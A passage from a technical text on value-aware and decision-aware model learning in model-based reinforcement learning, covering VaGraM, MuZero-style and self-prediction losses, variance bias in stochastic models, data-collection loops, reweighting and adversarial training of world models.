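Voelcker, Liao and colleagues proposed VaGraM (value-gradient weighted model loss), which uses the value function only at states in the data. Let $s'$ be the recorded next state and $\hat s'$ the model's prediction. If the two are close, a first-order expansion gives

$$V(\hat s') \approx V(s') + \nabla V(s')^{\top} (\hat s' - s')$$

The squared error in value is then approximately

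$$\big(V(\hat s') - V(s')\big)^2 \approx \big(\nabla V(s')^{\top} (\hat s' - s')\big)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla V(s')$ measures how much the value changes with each state variable, and it is evaluated at a state on which the value network has trained.

This approximation has a flaw of its own, because errors in different variables can cancel out. If the gradient is (4, 1), an error of 1 in the first variable and −4 in the second gives 4 − 4 = 0. An error a hundred times as large also gives zero, although the expansion is no longer valid that far from the recorded state. VaGraM therefore squares each variable's contribution before adding them up:

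$$\text{VaGraM} = \sum_{i} \sum_{d} \Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_d}(s'_i)\Big)^{2} \big(\hat s'_{i,d} - s'_{i,d}\big)^2$$

where $i$ runs over the recorded transitions and $d$ over the state variables. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum multiplied by the number of state variables is never smaller than the first-order loss. In effect it is an ordinary squared error with a separate weight for every variable in every transition.

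| Error in the two variables | Squared error | First-order loss | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −4) | 17 | 0 | 32 |
| (100, −400) | 170,000 | 0 | 320,000 |

VaGraM's loss for a transition is lowest only when the model predicts the recorded next state, provided no component of the value function's gradient is zero, so a model with enough capacity should learn to predict that state. In the pendulum task, the small network converged to about the same solution with VaGraM as with ordinary squared error, and VaGraM stayed stable as the value function changed.

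VaGraM can miss a sudden change in value, though. When a robot stands a few centimetres from the top of a staircase, small movements may hardly change the value of its state, so the gradient is close to zero. A model that wrongly predicts a position past the edge then gets only a small penalty. The original value-aware loss would penalize this error heavily if the value network assigned a low value to positions past the edge.

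### Small models and distracting inputs

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues also tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used MBPO, an existing algorithm that trains a policy on transitions that a model generates, and changed only the model's loss. They repeated each experiment 16 times.

With MBPO's usual networks, which have four hidden layers of 200 neurons, VaGraM and likelihood training did equally well. The team then shrank the networks to three and then two layers of 64 neurons each. With two layers, the agent using likelihood training couldn't keep the Hopper stable even briefly, while VaGraM kept almost all its original performance.

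In another experiment, the team added variables to the Hopper's observations that changed in complicated ways but had no effect on the robot or its reward. With five such variables, training with either loss still led to about the normal reward. As the number grew, likelihood training got worse because it used more of the model's capacity to predict them. At 15 variables, VaGraM earned much more reward than likelihood training. At 20, neither method could reliably stabilize the Hopper. The team's explanation is that the value network didn't have enough data to tell relevant variables from irrelevant ones, so the weights were no longer much use.

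As with SPO+, a large gain from VaGraM may mean that the model is too small, so anyone who can use a larger model should try likelihood training with it before trying VaGraM.

### Adding a loss for latent models

MuZero played games very well with a value-based loss while other value-aware methods were failing in continuous control. Its value loss differs from the one in Farahmand's iterative method mainly in the target. MuZero's target combines real rewards with a later value estimate, while Farahmand's is the estimated value of the real next state.

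Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) argue in *λ-models* that the design of the model explains most of the difference in performance. MuZero uses a latent model, which predicts the hidden states that an encoder network $\phi$ computes from the observations, whereas earlier tests of Farahmand's loss had mostly used models that predict the observations themselves. The value function can change sharply between similar observations, and a learned encoding can make these changes less abrupt.

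A latent model usually needs a second loss as well. Early in training the value estimates are poor, and in tasks with rare rewards they contain little information for a long time. Voelcker and colleagues therefore also train the model to predict its own encoding of the next observation:

$$\text{self-prediction loss} = \big\lVert\, f(\phi(s), a) - \mathrm{sg}[\phi(s')] \,\big\rVert^{2}$$

where $f$ is the latent model. The stop-gradient, written sg, holds the target fixed during each update, so training can't lower the loss by changing the target. The full loss adds the value error, the self-prediction error and the squared error in predicted reward.

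Voelcker and colleagues tested this on three simulated running robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Using a latent model raised the reward with every loss. Without the self-prediction loss, training with Farahmand's loss diverged completely in the higher-dimensional tasks. They conclude that the earlier negative results probably came from poor model design rather than from a limitation of the loss.

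The latent model also helped a baseline that had no value loss, so value-awareness doesn't explain all of the improvement. The value losses decisively beat this baseline only on the humanoid, the hardest of the three tasks. With smaller networks, the MuZero-style loss consistently beat the baseline on the two easier robots. Farahmand's loss also beat it, but its rewards were unstable. None of the small models beat a random baseline on the humanoid.

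How well each loss worked also depended on how the agent used the model. The agents improved their policies by differentiating the model's predicted return with respect to the policy. When Voelcker and colleagues replaced this gradient with one that doesn't use the model, rewards fell for every loss, and Farahmand's loss did far worse on the humanoid.

The value losses did no harm in these deterministic tasks. The paper calls them always preferable, but three simulated robots are weak evidence for such a general claim. The result can also change in a random environment. When the team added strong random noise to the humanoid's actions, the MuZero-style loss did no better than the baseline. Reward also fell with Farahmand's loss, but by less.

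### Why the loss can prefer a wrong model

In a random environment, the same action can lead to different next states. A stochastic model represents this by sampling a next state from a predicted distribution. Voelcker and colleagues showed in 2025 that the usual value-aware losses can then be lower for a model with the wrong expected value than for one with the correct expected value.

Let $Y$ be the value of the real next state and $\hat Y$ the value of the state that the model samples. The loss is the squared gap between them. The two samples are independent, so the cross terms vanish when the square is expanded around the two means, and

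$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y - Y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}\hat Y - \mathbb{E}Y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat Y) + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

The first term is the error that a value-aware loss should measure. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so it has no effect on training. The middle term is the variance of the model's predictions, and it penalizes the model for being random even when the environment is just as random.

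Suppose the real next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25.

| Model's prediction | Mean | Model's variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 with equal probability (the truth) | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 with probability 5/6, 10 with probability 1/6 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 0 | 26 |

The true model has the highest loss of the four. The model that always predicts a state worth 5 has half that loss, and its expected value is correct, so it gives the right result for a single Bellman update. A safety check that uses this model could still fail, because the model gives no chance of reaching the state worth 0, when the true chance is one half.

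The problem is more serious when no state is worth exactly 5. The proof by Voelcker and colleagues assumes such a case. If the only possible values are 0, 4 and 10, a model must be random to have the correct mean, but the model that always predicts 4 has the lowest loss. A planner that uses this model undervalues the action by 1. If another action is certain to bring a total of 4.5, the planner chooses it and loses 0.5 on average. More data won't help, because the wrong model has the lowest loss even when the averages are exact.

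### Subtracting the model's variance

Each recorded transition has only one real next state, but a model can generate any number of samples. Averaging the values of $k$ samples before comparing them with the value of the real next state reduces the unwanted term to $\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)/k$. Voelcker and colleagues then use the same samples to estimate the remaining term and subtract it. In expectation, this leaves only a constant plus the squared difference between the means, so the true model and "always 5" both score 25, and "always 4" scores 26.

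The formula for the correction in the paper's main text doesn't match its proof. The proof subtracts $\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)/k$, as it should. The printed formula subtracts the average squared deviation of the samples from their own mean, which has the expectation

$$\frac{k-1}{k}\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)$$

The two are equal only for $k = 2$. The experiments with simulated robots used $k = 4$, for which the printed formula would subtract three quarters of the variance instead of one quarter. The loss would then reward randomness. If the real next value were always 5, a model that predicted 0 or 10 with equal probability would have an expected loss 12.5 lower than the correct model's. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $k(k-1)$ instead gives the right expectation for every $k$ of at least 2.

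The MuZero loss needs a further change because it also trains the value function. Suppose the model is perfect and the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. When the model samples the state worth 0 but the recorded agent reached the one worth 10, training raises the estimated value of the sampled state towards 10. Over many samples the target for both states averages 5, so the loss by itself would train the value function to rate them equally. Subtracting the variance can correct the average value over the sampled states, but planning requires the value of each one. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function with ordinary Bellman targets.

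A deterministic model avoids the variance term because it predicts a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can be enough for one step, even in a random environment. If the states form a connected continuum and the value changes continuously across them, some state has exactly the average value of the possible next states, and the model can predict that state.

The self-prediction loss can interfere with the value-based loss because it pulls a deterministic model towards the average of the possible encodings, and the value of that average may differ from the average of their values. Suppose gusts push a drone past the left or the right side of a pole. Both outcomes are safe, but the average of the two positions is at the pole. The two losses are guaranteed to be compatible only if the value is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant.

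### Testing the correction

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments with 50 states each, where they could compute the true values. They varied how random the transitions were and how much the model could represent. The corrected version of Farahmand's loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value, except in nearly deterministic environments, where the correction made no difference. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in those environments, because the models started out very random and the loss then trained the value function toward the wrong values. Even with the correction, training with the MuZero-style loss tended to get stuck in environments with little randomness.

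They then ran experiments on seven tasks with a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog. They tried both stochastic and deterministic models, although both simulators are deterministic. The agents also used the model to search for actions at decision time.

| | Humanoid | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the MuZero-style loss | Clear improvement | Little effect |
| Random or deterministic model | Deterministic model with Farahmand's loss did best | Random models did better |

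The correction made less difference for Farahmand's loss. It made the models' predictions more random, as expected, but hardly changed their error in value. Having the right amount of randomness may therefore matter less in these tasks than training the value function correctly.

The advantage of stochastic models for the dog is surprising, since the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes it harder for the critic to exploit model errors. An error that raises the value of one exact state has less effect when the model spreads its predictions over nearby states. Stochastic models did not have this advantage for the humanoid, so a team would need to test both stochastic and deterministic models.

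### What current agents use

Agents that plan or learn with world models still use different losses. MBPO and Dreamer, an agent that learns from trajectories generated by a latent model, train their models to fit the whole distribution of next states, regardless of value. MuZero originally trained its model only on errors in predicted reward, value and policy. TD-MPC and its 2024 successor TD-MPC2, which control simulated robots, combine a MuZero-style value loss with self-prediction.

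By mid-2025, most value-aware methods used some form of self-prediction as a second loss, according to Voelcker and colleagues. They based their experiments on TD-MPC because the original MuZero takes an extreme amount of compute to run and, as far as they know, has no reliable open-source replication. They decided against Dreamer's design for their stochastic model because it needs much more compute and, in their view, hasn't performed strongly in continuous control. They also cite evidence that reconstructing observations can be a poor way to learn features for predicting value.

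Their ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, support mixing the two losses:

| Training | Dog | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss and self-prediction | Strongest | Strongest |
| Self-prediction without the value loss | Slightly better than no model on the running task | Failed |
| Value loss without self-prediction | Struggled on all tasks | Failed |
| No model, same network design | No strong results | No strong results |

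Without self-prediction, Farahmand's loss had diverged in the 2023 experiments, but it remained stable here. That stability was not enough to learn the humanoid tasks. Removing self-prediction hurt the MuZero-style loss more than Farahmand's, because the MuZero-style targets made learning less stable.

Adding self-prediction to a value loss also limits errors in parts of the encoding that don't currently affect the value, because self-prediction penalizes errors in every part. It can't recover information that the encoder has already discarded. If an obstacle has never affected the reward, the encoder may leave it out, and the model can then predict its own encodings perfectly without representing the obstacle. Reconstructing the observations encourages the encoder to keep the obstacle, but also to use capacity on irrelevant details such as passing clouds. A team that expects to change the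 reward or add a safety check later may prefer reconstruction, even if self-prediction gives better results on the present task.

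## Training the model together with its planner

A model needs to be accurate for the actions its planner will choose and the states it will reach, but both depend on the model. A team therefore can't collect exactly the right data in advance, and each correction to the model may lead the planner to different states and actions. Value-aware losses have the same problem because they are also averages over data already collected.

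The simplest response is a loop in which the team plans with the current model, carries out the plan, adds the outcome to the data and retrains the model.

### Five actions

Suppose a planner repeatedly chooses one of five actions. There is no noise, and retraining corrects the predicted value of any action the planner has tried but leaves the others unchanged.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 | Planner's choice |
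|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 9 | |
| First model | 7.5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 4 | Action 4 |
| After one trial | 7.5 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 | Action 3 |
| After two trials | 7.5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Action 1 |
| After three trials | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Action 1 again |

The loop corrected both overrated actions, but only because the planner took them and earned 2 and 3. The planner then settled on action 1. It never tries action 5, the best one, because the predicted value of 4 is too low, so a regret of 9 − 8 = 1 remains however long the loop runs. The loop corrects overestimates because they lead the planner to try the overrated actions, but underestimates remain because the planner avoids the actions they affect.

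### Keeping exploration data in the loop

Control engineers have long alternated between testing a controller and collecting more data where it did badly. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee that holds even if the model family doesn't contain the true system.

They first analysed training without a loop. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of states and actions in the exploration data, which might come from an expert or from random actions. For a policy $\pi$ that visits states and actions with distribution $D_\pi$, define the mismatch, which plays much the same role as the coefficient $\bar C$ in Farahmand's bound:

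$$c(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{D_{\pi}(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

If a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, its mismatch is at least 200. Let $J$ be the expected total cost, so that lower is better. The policy $\hat\pi$ found with the model then satisfies, for any other policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\, H\, \epsilon$$

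Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's shortfall in the model, $\epsilon$ is the average prediction error on the exploration data, and $H$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the range of the one-step cost. When $\gamma = 0.9$, $H$ is 90 times that range.

The mismatch of $\hat\pi$ is the troublesome term because nobody knows $\hat\pi$ before training. Ross and Bagnell expect this mismatch to be large in practice, because the planner is likely to exploit the model's errors where data are scarce.

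Their loop takes half of each round's data from $\nu$ and half from running the current policy. After $N$ rounds, the best policy found satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + c(\pi')\, H\, \big(\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}} + \bar\epsilon_{\text{online}}\big)$$

The mismatch of $\hat\pi$ no longer appears, because the data now include the learned policies' visits. The term $\bar\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the best single model in the family on all the data collected, and $\bar\epsilon_{\text{online}}$ is how much worse the successive models did than that one. For suitable training methods, $\bar\epsilon_{\text{online}}$ shrinks to zero, typically as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

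The bound still includes the mismatch of the comparison policy $\pi'$. In the five-action example, if exploration picks each action equally often, the policy that always takes action 5 has a mismatch of 5, so the bound covers it. If exploration never picks action 5, the mismatch is infinite, and the planner could miss that action forever without violating the bound. Ten random trials have about an 89% chance of including action 5. But a random trial yields a reward of 5.8 on average, 2.2 less than action 1, so exploring is worthwhile only if many decisions follow.

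Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, repeating each experiment 20 times. The helicopter had to either hover or circle with its nose pointing at the centre. They tried three sources of exploration data: noisy copies of the desired trajectory, an expert controller, and the expert controller with added noise. The loop beat one-off training with each source and always reached good performance. In the hovering tests, one-off training did well with only one of the three. In these tests, the loop also eventually outperformed the expert controller, which relied on a linear approximation that was less accurate far from the hover position.

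They also ran an older version of the loop that used expert data only in the first round. It improved at first, then plateaued at a worse level, which they attribute to the lack of further exploration. An even split between exploration data and the current policy's data also matters because a limited model can ignore the exploration data if they make up only a small share, and fit the policy's data instead.

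### When the model is too small to repair

The guarantee is that either the loop finds a good policy or no model in the family has low error on the collected data.

The five actions can illustrate the second. Suppose the model is restricted so that its predictions for actions 3 and 4 must add up to 19, as they do at the start. The planner tries action 4 and earns 2. Lowering that prediction to 2 raises the one for action 3 to 17, so the planner tries action 3 and earns 3. The least-squares fit to both results is 10 for action 3 and 9 for action 4, so both predictions are 7 too high. The planner tries action 3 again. With two results for action 3 and one for action 4, the best fit is about 7.7 and 11.3, so the planner returns to action 4. It keeps switching between the two worst actions and never tries action 1.

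Each repair has moved the error to the other action. A team can detect this because the error on the collected data stays high no matter how many rounds it runs. The team then needs a more flexible model.

### Retraining recent world models on their planners' plans

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* fine-tuned two image-based world models on the planner's failed grasps, as described earlier, and then retrained the planner. Success at moving a cube rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other.

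Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of these trials, because the cube sometimes starts near enough to its goal. As a percentage of the possible improvement over doing nothing, the scores rose from 83.4 to 88.6 for the first world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 for the second. The experiment ran two rounds of retraining and kept whichever did better in validation. The first round did better for the first world model, so a second round doesn't always help. The experiment compared the retrained models only with the original ones, so some of the gain may come just from having more data.

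In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested retraining with a planner that adjusts its actions by gradient descent through the model. They planned from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end, ran the planned actions in a simulator, and fine-tuned the model on the true outcomes. The success rate rose from 68% to 88% in a maze, but stayed at 76% for pushing a T-shaped block and at 80% for steering through a door in a wall.

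They also measured the gap between the real and predicted distance to the goal at the end of a plan. In the maze, retraining improved the success rate but did not reduce this gap. When a planner that samples many action sequences used the original model, there was almost no gap. Which errors matter therefore depends on how the planner searches as well as on what the model has learned.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data were not necessarily the cause. The predicted distance to the goal has many false minima as the actions vary, and retraining on more trajectories hardly smoothed them out. Their conclusion is plausible, but they used only 6,000 new trajectories for the block and 500 for the maze, and fine-tuned for a single epoch. Several rounds of collecting data and retraining, as in Ross and Bagnell, might do better.

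### Reweighting stored data

A team that already has a large store of data can give more weight to the parts that resemble what the current policy does. Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching*, derive such weights from a bound on the real return. A policy's transition occupancy is the relative frequency with which it experiences each combination of state, action and next state, with later steps discounted. Write $d_{\text{real}}$ for this distribution in the environment and $d_{\text{model}}$ for the one in the model. Then, for positive rewards,

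$$\log J(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{model}}}\big[\log r(s,a)\big] - D\big(d_{\text{model}} \,\|\, d_{\text{real}}\big) + \text{constant}$$

where $J$ is now the expected return and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The policy is trained on the first term and the model on the second. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used distribution matching to learn a transition model.

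Estimating $d_{\text{model}}$ directly would mean running long trajectories in the model, where errors build up. Ma and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

1. They train a classifier to tell the current policy's transitions from the rest of the store. They use the latest 1,000 transitions as a stand-in for the current policy's.
2. A second network adjusts the resulting weights so that they are consistent over time, meaning that the weight arriving in a state matches the weight leaving it.
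3. They fit the model by ordinary likelihood training with these weights.

To make this work from stored data, they add a second penalty that keeps $d_{\text{model}}$ close to that data, so the training objective is no longer exactly the bound.

In the first test of occupancy matching, a car had to drive along a smooth road through rocks. Most of the data came from random driving over the whole map. The model was linear, so it couldn't represent the rocks. With equal weights, the random data dominated the fit and the car did badly. Occupancy matching put the weight on the road and earned far more reward. The test used one expert trajectory as the current policy, so it resembles the earlier weighting by distance from one.

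They then tested five simulated robots, with four runs each. Occupancy matching did best overall on four of them, and on the humanoid its reward was at least 60% higher than that of MBPO with ordinary likelihood training. A rival method that favours recent data improved faster at first on the easier robots, but ended with lower rewards. VaGraM's results varied widely and depended on the type of network. The reward curves show the best average return reached so far, so any later collapse would not appear.

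Reweighting uses what is in the store but can't add to it. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a similar method called retargeting, which weights each recorded action by

$$\frac{\text{probability that the target policy takes the action}}{\text{probability that the behaviour policy took it}}$$

The target policy at first picks all actions equally often, and later follows the planner's own distribution of actions. Suppose there are five actions and the behaviour policy took action 4 in 2% of cases. Recordings of action 4 then start with a weight of 0.2/0.02 = 10. If the planner chooses action 4 in 80% of cases, their weight rises to 0.8/0.02 = 40, and a few recordings, including any noise in them, determine most of the fit. If the behaviour policy never took action 4, there are no recordings of it to weight.

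Dividing by small estimated probabilities can make the weights unstable. In *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a form of regression that avoids estimating this ratio separately. The alternative in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* is to execute chosen actions, add the recordings to the training data and retrain. The number of new recordings is fixed, and a rule determines where to collect them.

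### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach and colleagues go further and train both parts on the same lower bound. The policy acts in the learned model $q$ and receives a modified reward:

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma) \log r(s,a) + \log \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

The middle term penalizes transitions to which the model assigns a higher probability than the real environment $p$ does. As long as rewards are positive, the expected discounted sum of $\tilde r$ is at most the logarithm of the real expected return, for every policy and every model. A policy that does well on the modified reward in the model is therefore guaranteed to do well in the real environment, and any update to the policy or the model that raises the bound also raises the guaranteed return.

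The real probabilities are unknown, so a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell real transitions from generated ones. If it gives a transition a probability $C$ of being real, the penalty term is $\log\big(C/(1-C)\big)$. The term is −2.2 when $C = 0.1$ and 0 when $C = 0.5$.

The model that maximizes this bound is usually not the true one. Suppose an action leads to a return of 2 or 8 with equal probability, so its true expected return is 5. Without the discount terms, the bound for a single step is the expected value of $\log R + \log(p/q)$ under the model, where $R$ is the return.

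| Model's probability of the return of 8 | Expected return in the model | Return guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 4.55 |

The second model has the best bound, even though it overstates the chance of the good outcome. This error does no harm as long as the planner uses the modified reward, which brings 6.8 back down to 5. But anyone who reads the model's predictions directly, for example to check safety, will see a 20% chance of the bad outcome when the real chance is 50%.

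Eysenbach and colleagues see the optimism as an aid to exploration. In a small grid where random slips move the agent in any direction, their model predicted slips towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one trained with the true model. In another grid with obstacles, they forced the model to make the same predictions for all nine squares in each block, so it couldn't represent walls correctly. The penalty kept the agent away from the affected squares. Without it, the agent tried to go through a wall.

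The guarantee requires a perfect classifier, but a trained classifier has no examples of real transitions where the agent has never been. The penalty also discourages exploration and lowered performance in larger robot tasks. For these tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's objective and kept only the new model loss. The agent then did about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better on all four tasks with a robotic hand. Because the policy was trained without the penalty, these results provide little evidence about the bound itself.

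In these experiments, some of the models' errors made the tasks easier in the model than in the actual environment. In one task, the puck drifted towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it, and in another, the running robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping than it should have been. Without the penalty, the policy's objective doesn't discourage it from relying on such errors, although regular real data can still correct them.

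### Passing gradients through the planner

Some methods train the model directly on the real result of the plan. Eysenbach and colleagues cite *Differentiable MPC* (Amos and colleagues, 2018) as an example. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which the planner optimizes a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, and plans again.

Let $\hat J(a;\theta)$ be the return that a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts for a plan $a$, let $a^{*}$ be the plan that maximizes it, and let $J$ be the real return. By the chain rule,

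$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{dJ}{da^{*}} \cdot \frac{da^{*}}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{da^{*}}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^{2} \hat J}{\partial a^{2}}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^{2} \hat J}{\partial a\, \partial \theta}$$

The second formula holds because $\hat J$ has zero slope at its maximum. It gives the change in the plan without tracing every step of the search.

Suppose the model predicts a return of $\hat J = b - (a - \theta)^2$ and the real return is $5 - (a-3)^2$. The planner chooses $a = \theta$. If $\theta$ is 1, the plan has a real return of 1, and the gradient raises $\theta$ towards 3, where the real return is 5. The parameter $b$ has no effect on the plan, so its gradient is always zero. If $b$ starts at 50, training ends with the best plan but a predicted return of 50, ten times the real one. SPO+ likewise did not constrain the overall level of the costs.

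The approach also needs the slope of the real return, which requires a differentiable simulator, an estimate from trials, or a substitute such as the distance from an expert's actions. The gradient describes only small changes around the current plan. When the planner chooses among discrete actions, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it would not correct any of the five predictions in the example. If the search stops at a poor local maximum, training improves the plan there but may never reach a better maximum.

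### Training against a search for errors

All of these methods wait for the planner to find the model's errors. Another approach is to look for them deliberately.

Agrawal and colleagues do this without any new trials. They take recorded transitions and change the encoded state and the action slightly, in whichever direction most increases the model's error. They then train the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway:

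$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_z| \leq \epsilon_z,\; |\delta_a| \leq \epsilon_a} \big\lVert f_\theta\big(\phi(s) + \delta_z,\; a + \delta_a\big) - \phi(s') \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder and $f_\theta$ is the model. Finding the worst change exactly would be slow, so the method uses the same kind of one-step approximation as Farhat's attacks, which needs only twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

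| Task | Original model | Retrained on its plans | Trained on perturbed inputs | Original model, sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Door in a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with an arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Pushing particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Pushing a rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |

(The first four rows give the percentage of successful trials. The last two give a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the final shape matched the goal. All but the last column use the gradient-based planner.)

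Training on perturbed inputs improved the results on all six tasks, removed many of the false minima and reduced the gap between predicted and real outcomes. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance. The comparison with retraining is also uneven, because the perturbed training used three to four times as many trajectories for the block and the maze.

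The training target is also inexact, because the model learns to predict the same state after slightly different actions, which lead to slightly different states. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes, which helps a gradient-based planner, but it could also make the model miss real differences between outcomes. In the door task, large changes to the encoded state could reduce success considerably.

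The team kept the encoder fixed, but training the predictor cannot make up for an encoder that confuses two situations. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) proves this for observations that an attacker has altered.

Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, search for errors with a policy that acts in the real environment. They used Minecraft and a video model with 1.3 billion parameters. The policy earns a reward when the model mispredicts what happens next:

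$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{score}\big] - c\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The score combines the error in the encoded video, the error in the predicted motion, and the change in error since the last check, so that cases the model has learned get lower priority. The second term penalizes the policy for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed policy pretrained for the game. The model then trains on equal parts of the failures found this way and the original recordings.

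With a weak penalty ($c = 0.5$), the policy learned to swing the camera rapidly. This produced large prediction errors, but training on them wasted the model's capacity on behaviour that no useful plan contains. Stronger penalties prevented the camera swinging. Güzel and colleagues report that their model predicted better than one trained with the same computing budget on the reference policy's own play, including on tasks that neither model had seen in training. These tests measure predicted video, so they don't establish whether a planner would make better decisions.

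Unlike a planner, an adversary picks actions by how wrong the model is likely to be about them, which can lead it to the best action. In the five-action example, the first model is wrong by 8 about action 4, by 6 about action 3 and by 5 about action 5. An adversary that found the largest errors first would try action 5 on its third trial, and the planner would then choose that action and have no regret. A real adversary doesn't know the errors beforehand and has to learn from past trials where they are likely to be. It also spends trials on errors that don't affect any decision.

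### Plans that are too dangerous to try

The loop corrects the model's overestimate of a plan only after the machine has carried it out. This is unacceptable when a bad plan could wreck the machine or injure someone rather than just drop a cube, and the loop tries the most overrated plans first. Ross and Bagnell stopped their simulated helicopter's training flights whenever it strayed too far from the hover position, but a real helicopter would have had to recover. A team can run the trials in a simulator instead, but the simulator has to be accurate for the plans that exploit the model's errors.

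With fixed data and no simulator, the loop can't run. The team can still reweight the recordings or train on perturbed copies of them, but neither shows what happens after an action that nobody has recorded. It can also restrict the search instead of retraining the model, for example by sampling plans close to those of a trusted policy. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that this reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. If the planner in the example could choose only between actions 1 and 2, it would pick action 1 immediately. Its regret would be 1, the same as at the end of the loop, without anyone having to try actions 3 and 4.

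## Finding where the reweighted error has gone

A planner that stays close to a trusted policy avoids some of the model's errors without removing them. Decision-aware training might do something similar, by improving the predictions that today's decisions depend on and leaving larger errors elsewhere. The argument for this suspicion has four steps:

1. The model has too little capacity or data to predict everything well.
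2. A weighted loss makes training use that capacity on the cases with high weights.
3. Errors on the other cases therefore rise.
4. Sooner or later, the planner depends on those other cases.

Some researchers move prediction error on purpose. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020) proposes a model that predicts the difference between the next state and the goal. This makes states near the goal easier to predict, so the remaining error lies mostly in states further from it.

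Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, built a small environment where all four steps hold. An agent can move along either of two axes. Each move covers 1.5 units on the first axis and 5 on the second, but the model has a single number for both distances.

| Training | Predicted step | Error, first axis | Error, second axis |
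|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Decision-focused | about 1.5 | about 0 | about 3.5 |

The training reward depends only on the first axis, so the decision-focused model predicts that axis correctly. The two errors add up to 3.5 in both rows, which means training has moved all of the error to the second axis.

The reward then changes so that the agent also gets reward for moving along the second axis, up to 13 units, and a large penalty beyond that. An agent at 10 that expects a step of 1.5 takes it, lands at 15 and incurs the penalty. The likelihood-trained model predicts 13.25, so its planner avoids the step. Sharma and colleagues found that the decision-focused model's return fell significantly as the reward became less like the one used in training, while the likelihood-trained model tended to transfer better.

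### Where the argument can fail

A large network may have enough capacity to fit all its training examples, however they are weighted. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) put different weights on the training examples of deep classifiers. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded over later epochs as long as the network could separate the classes. Some kinds of regularization restored part of the effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also describes how models trained with different example weights end up with similar solutions. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) cites an older result that weights can have no effect when the model family contains the true model. These results suggest that in a big enough model, reweighting may not reduce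 the error much or shift much of it elsewhere.

Errors on the other cases also don't have to rise, because the total error isn't fixed. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* shows that the gradient of regret is the gradient of squared error with the components that don't affect the decision filtered out. This gradient doesn't push those components to get worse, though they may change as a side effect. The paper's method was also more robust than others to changes in the decision's constraints.

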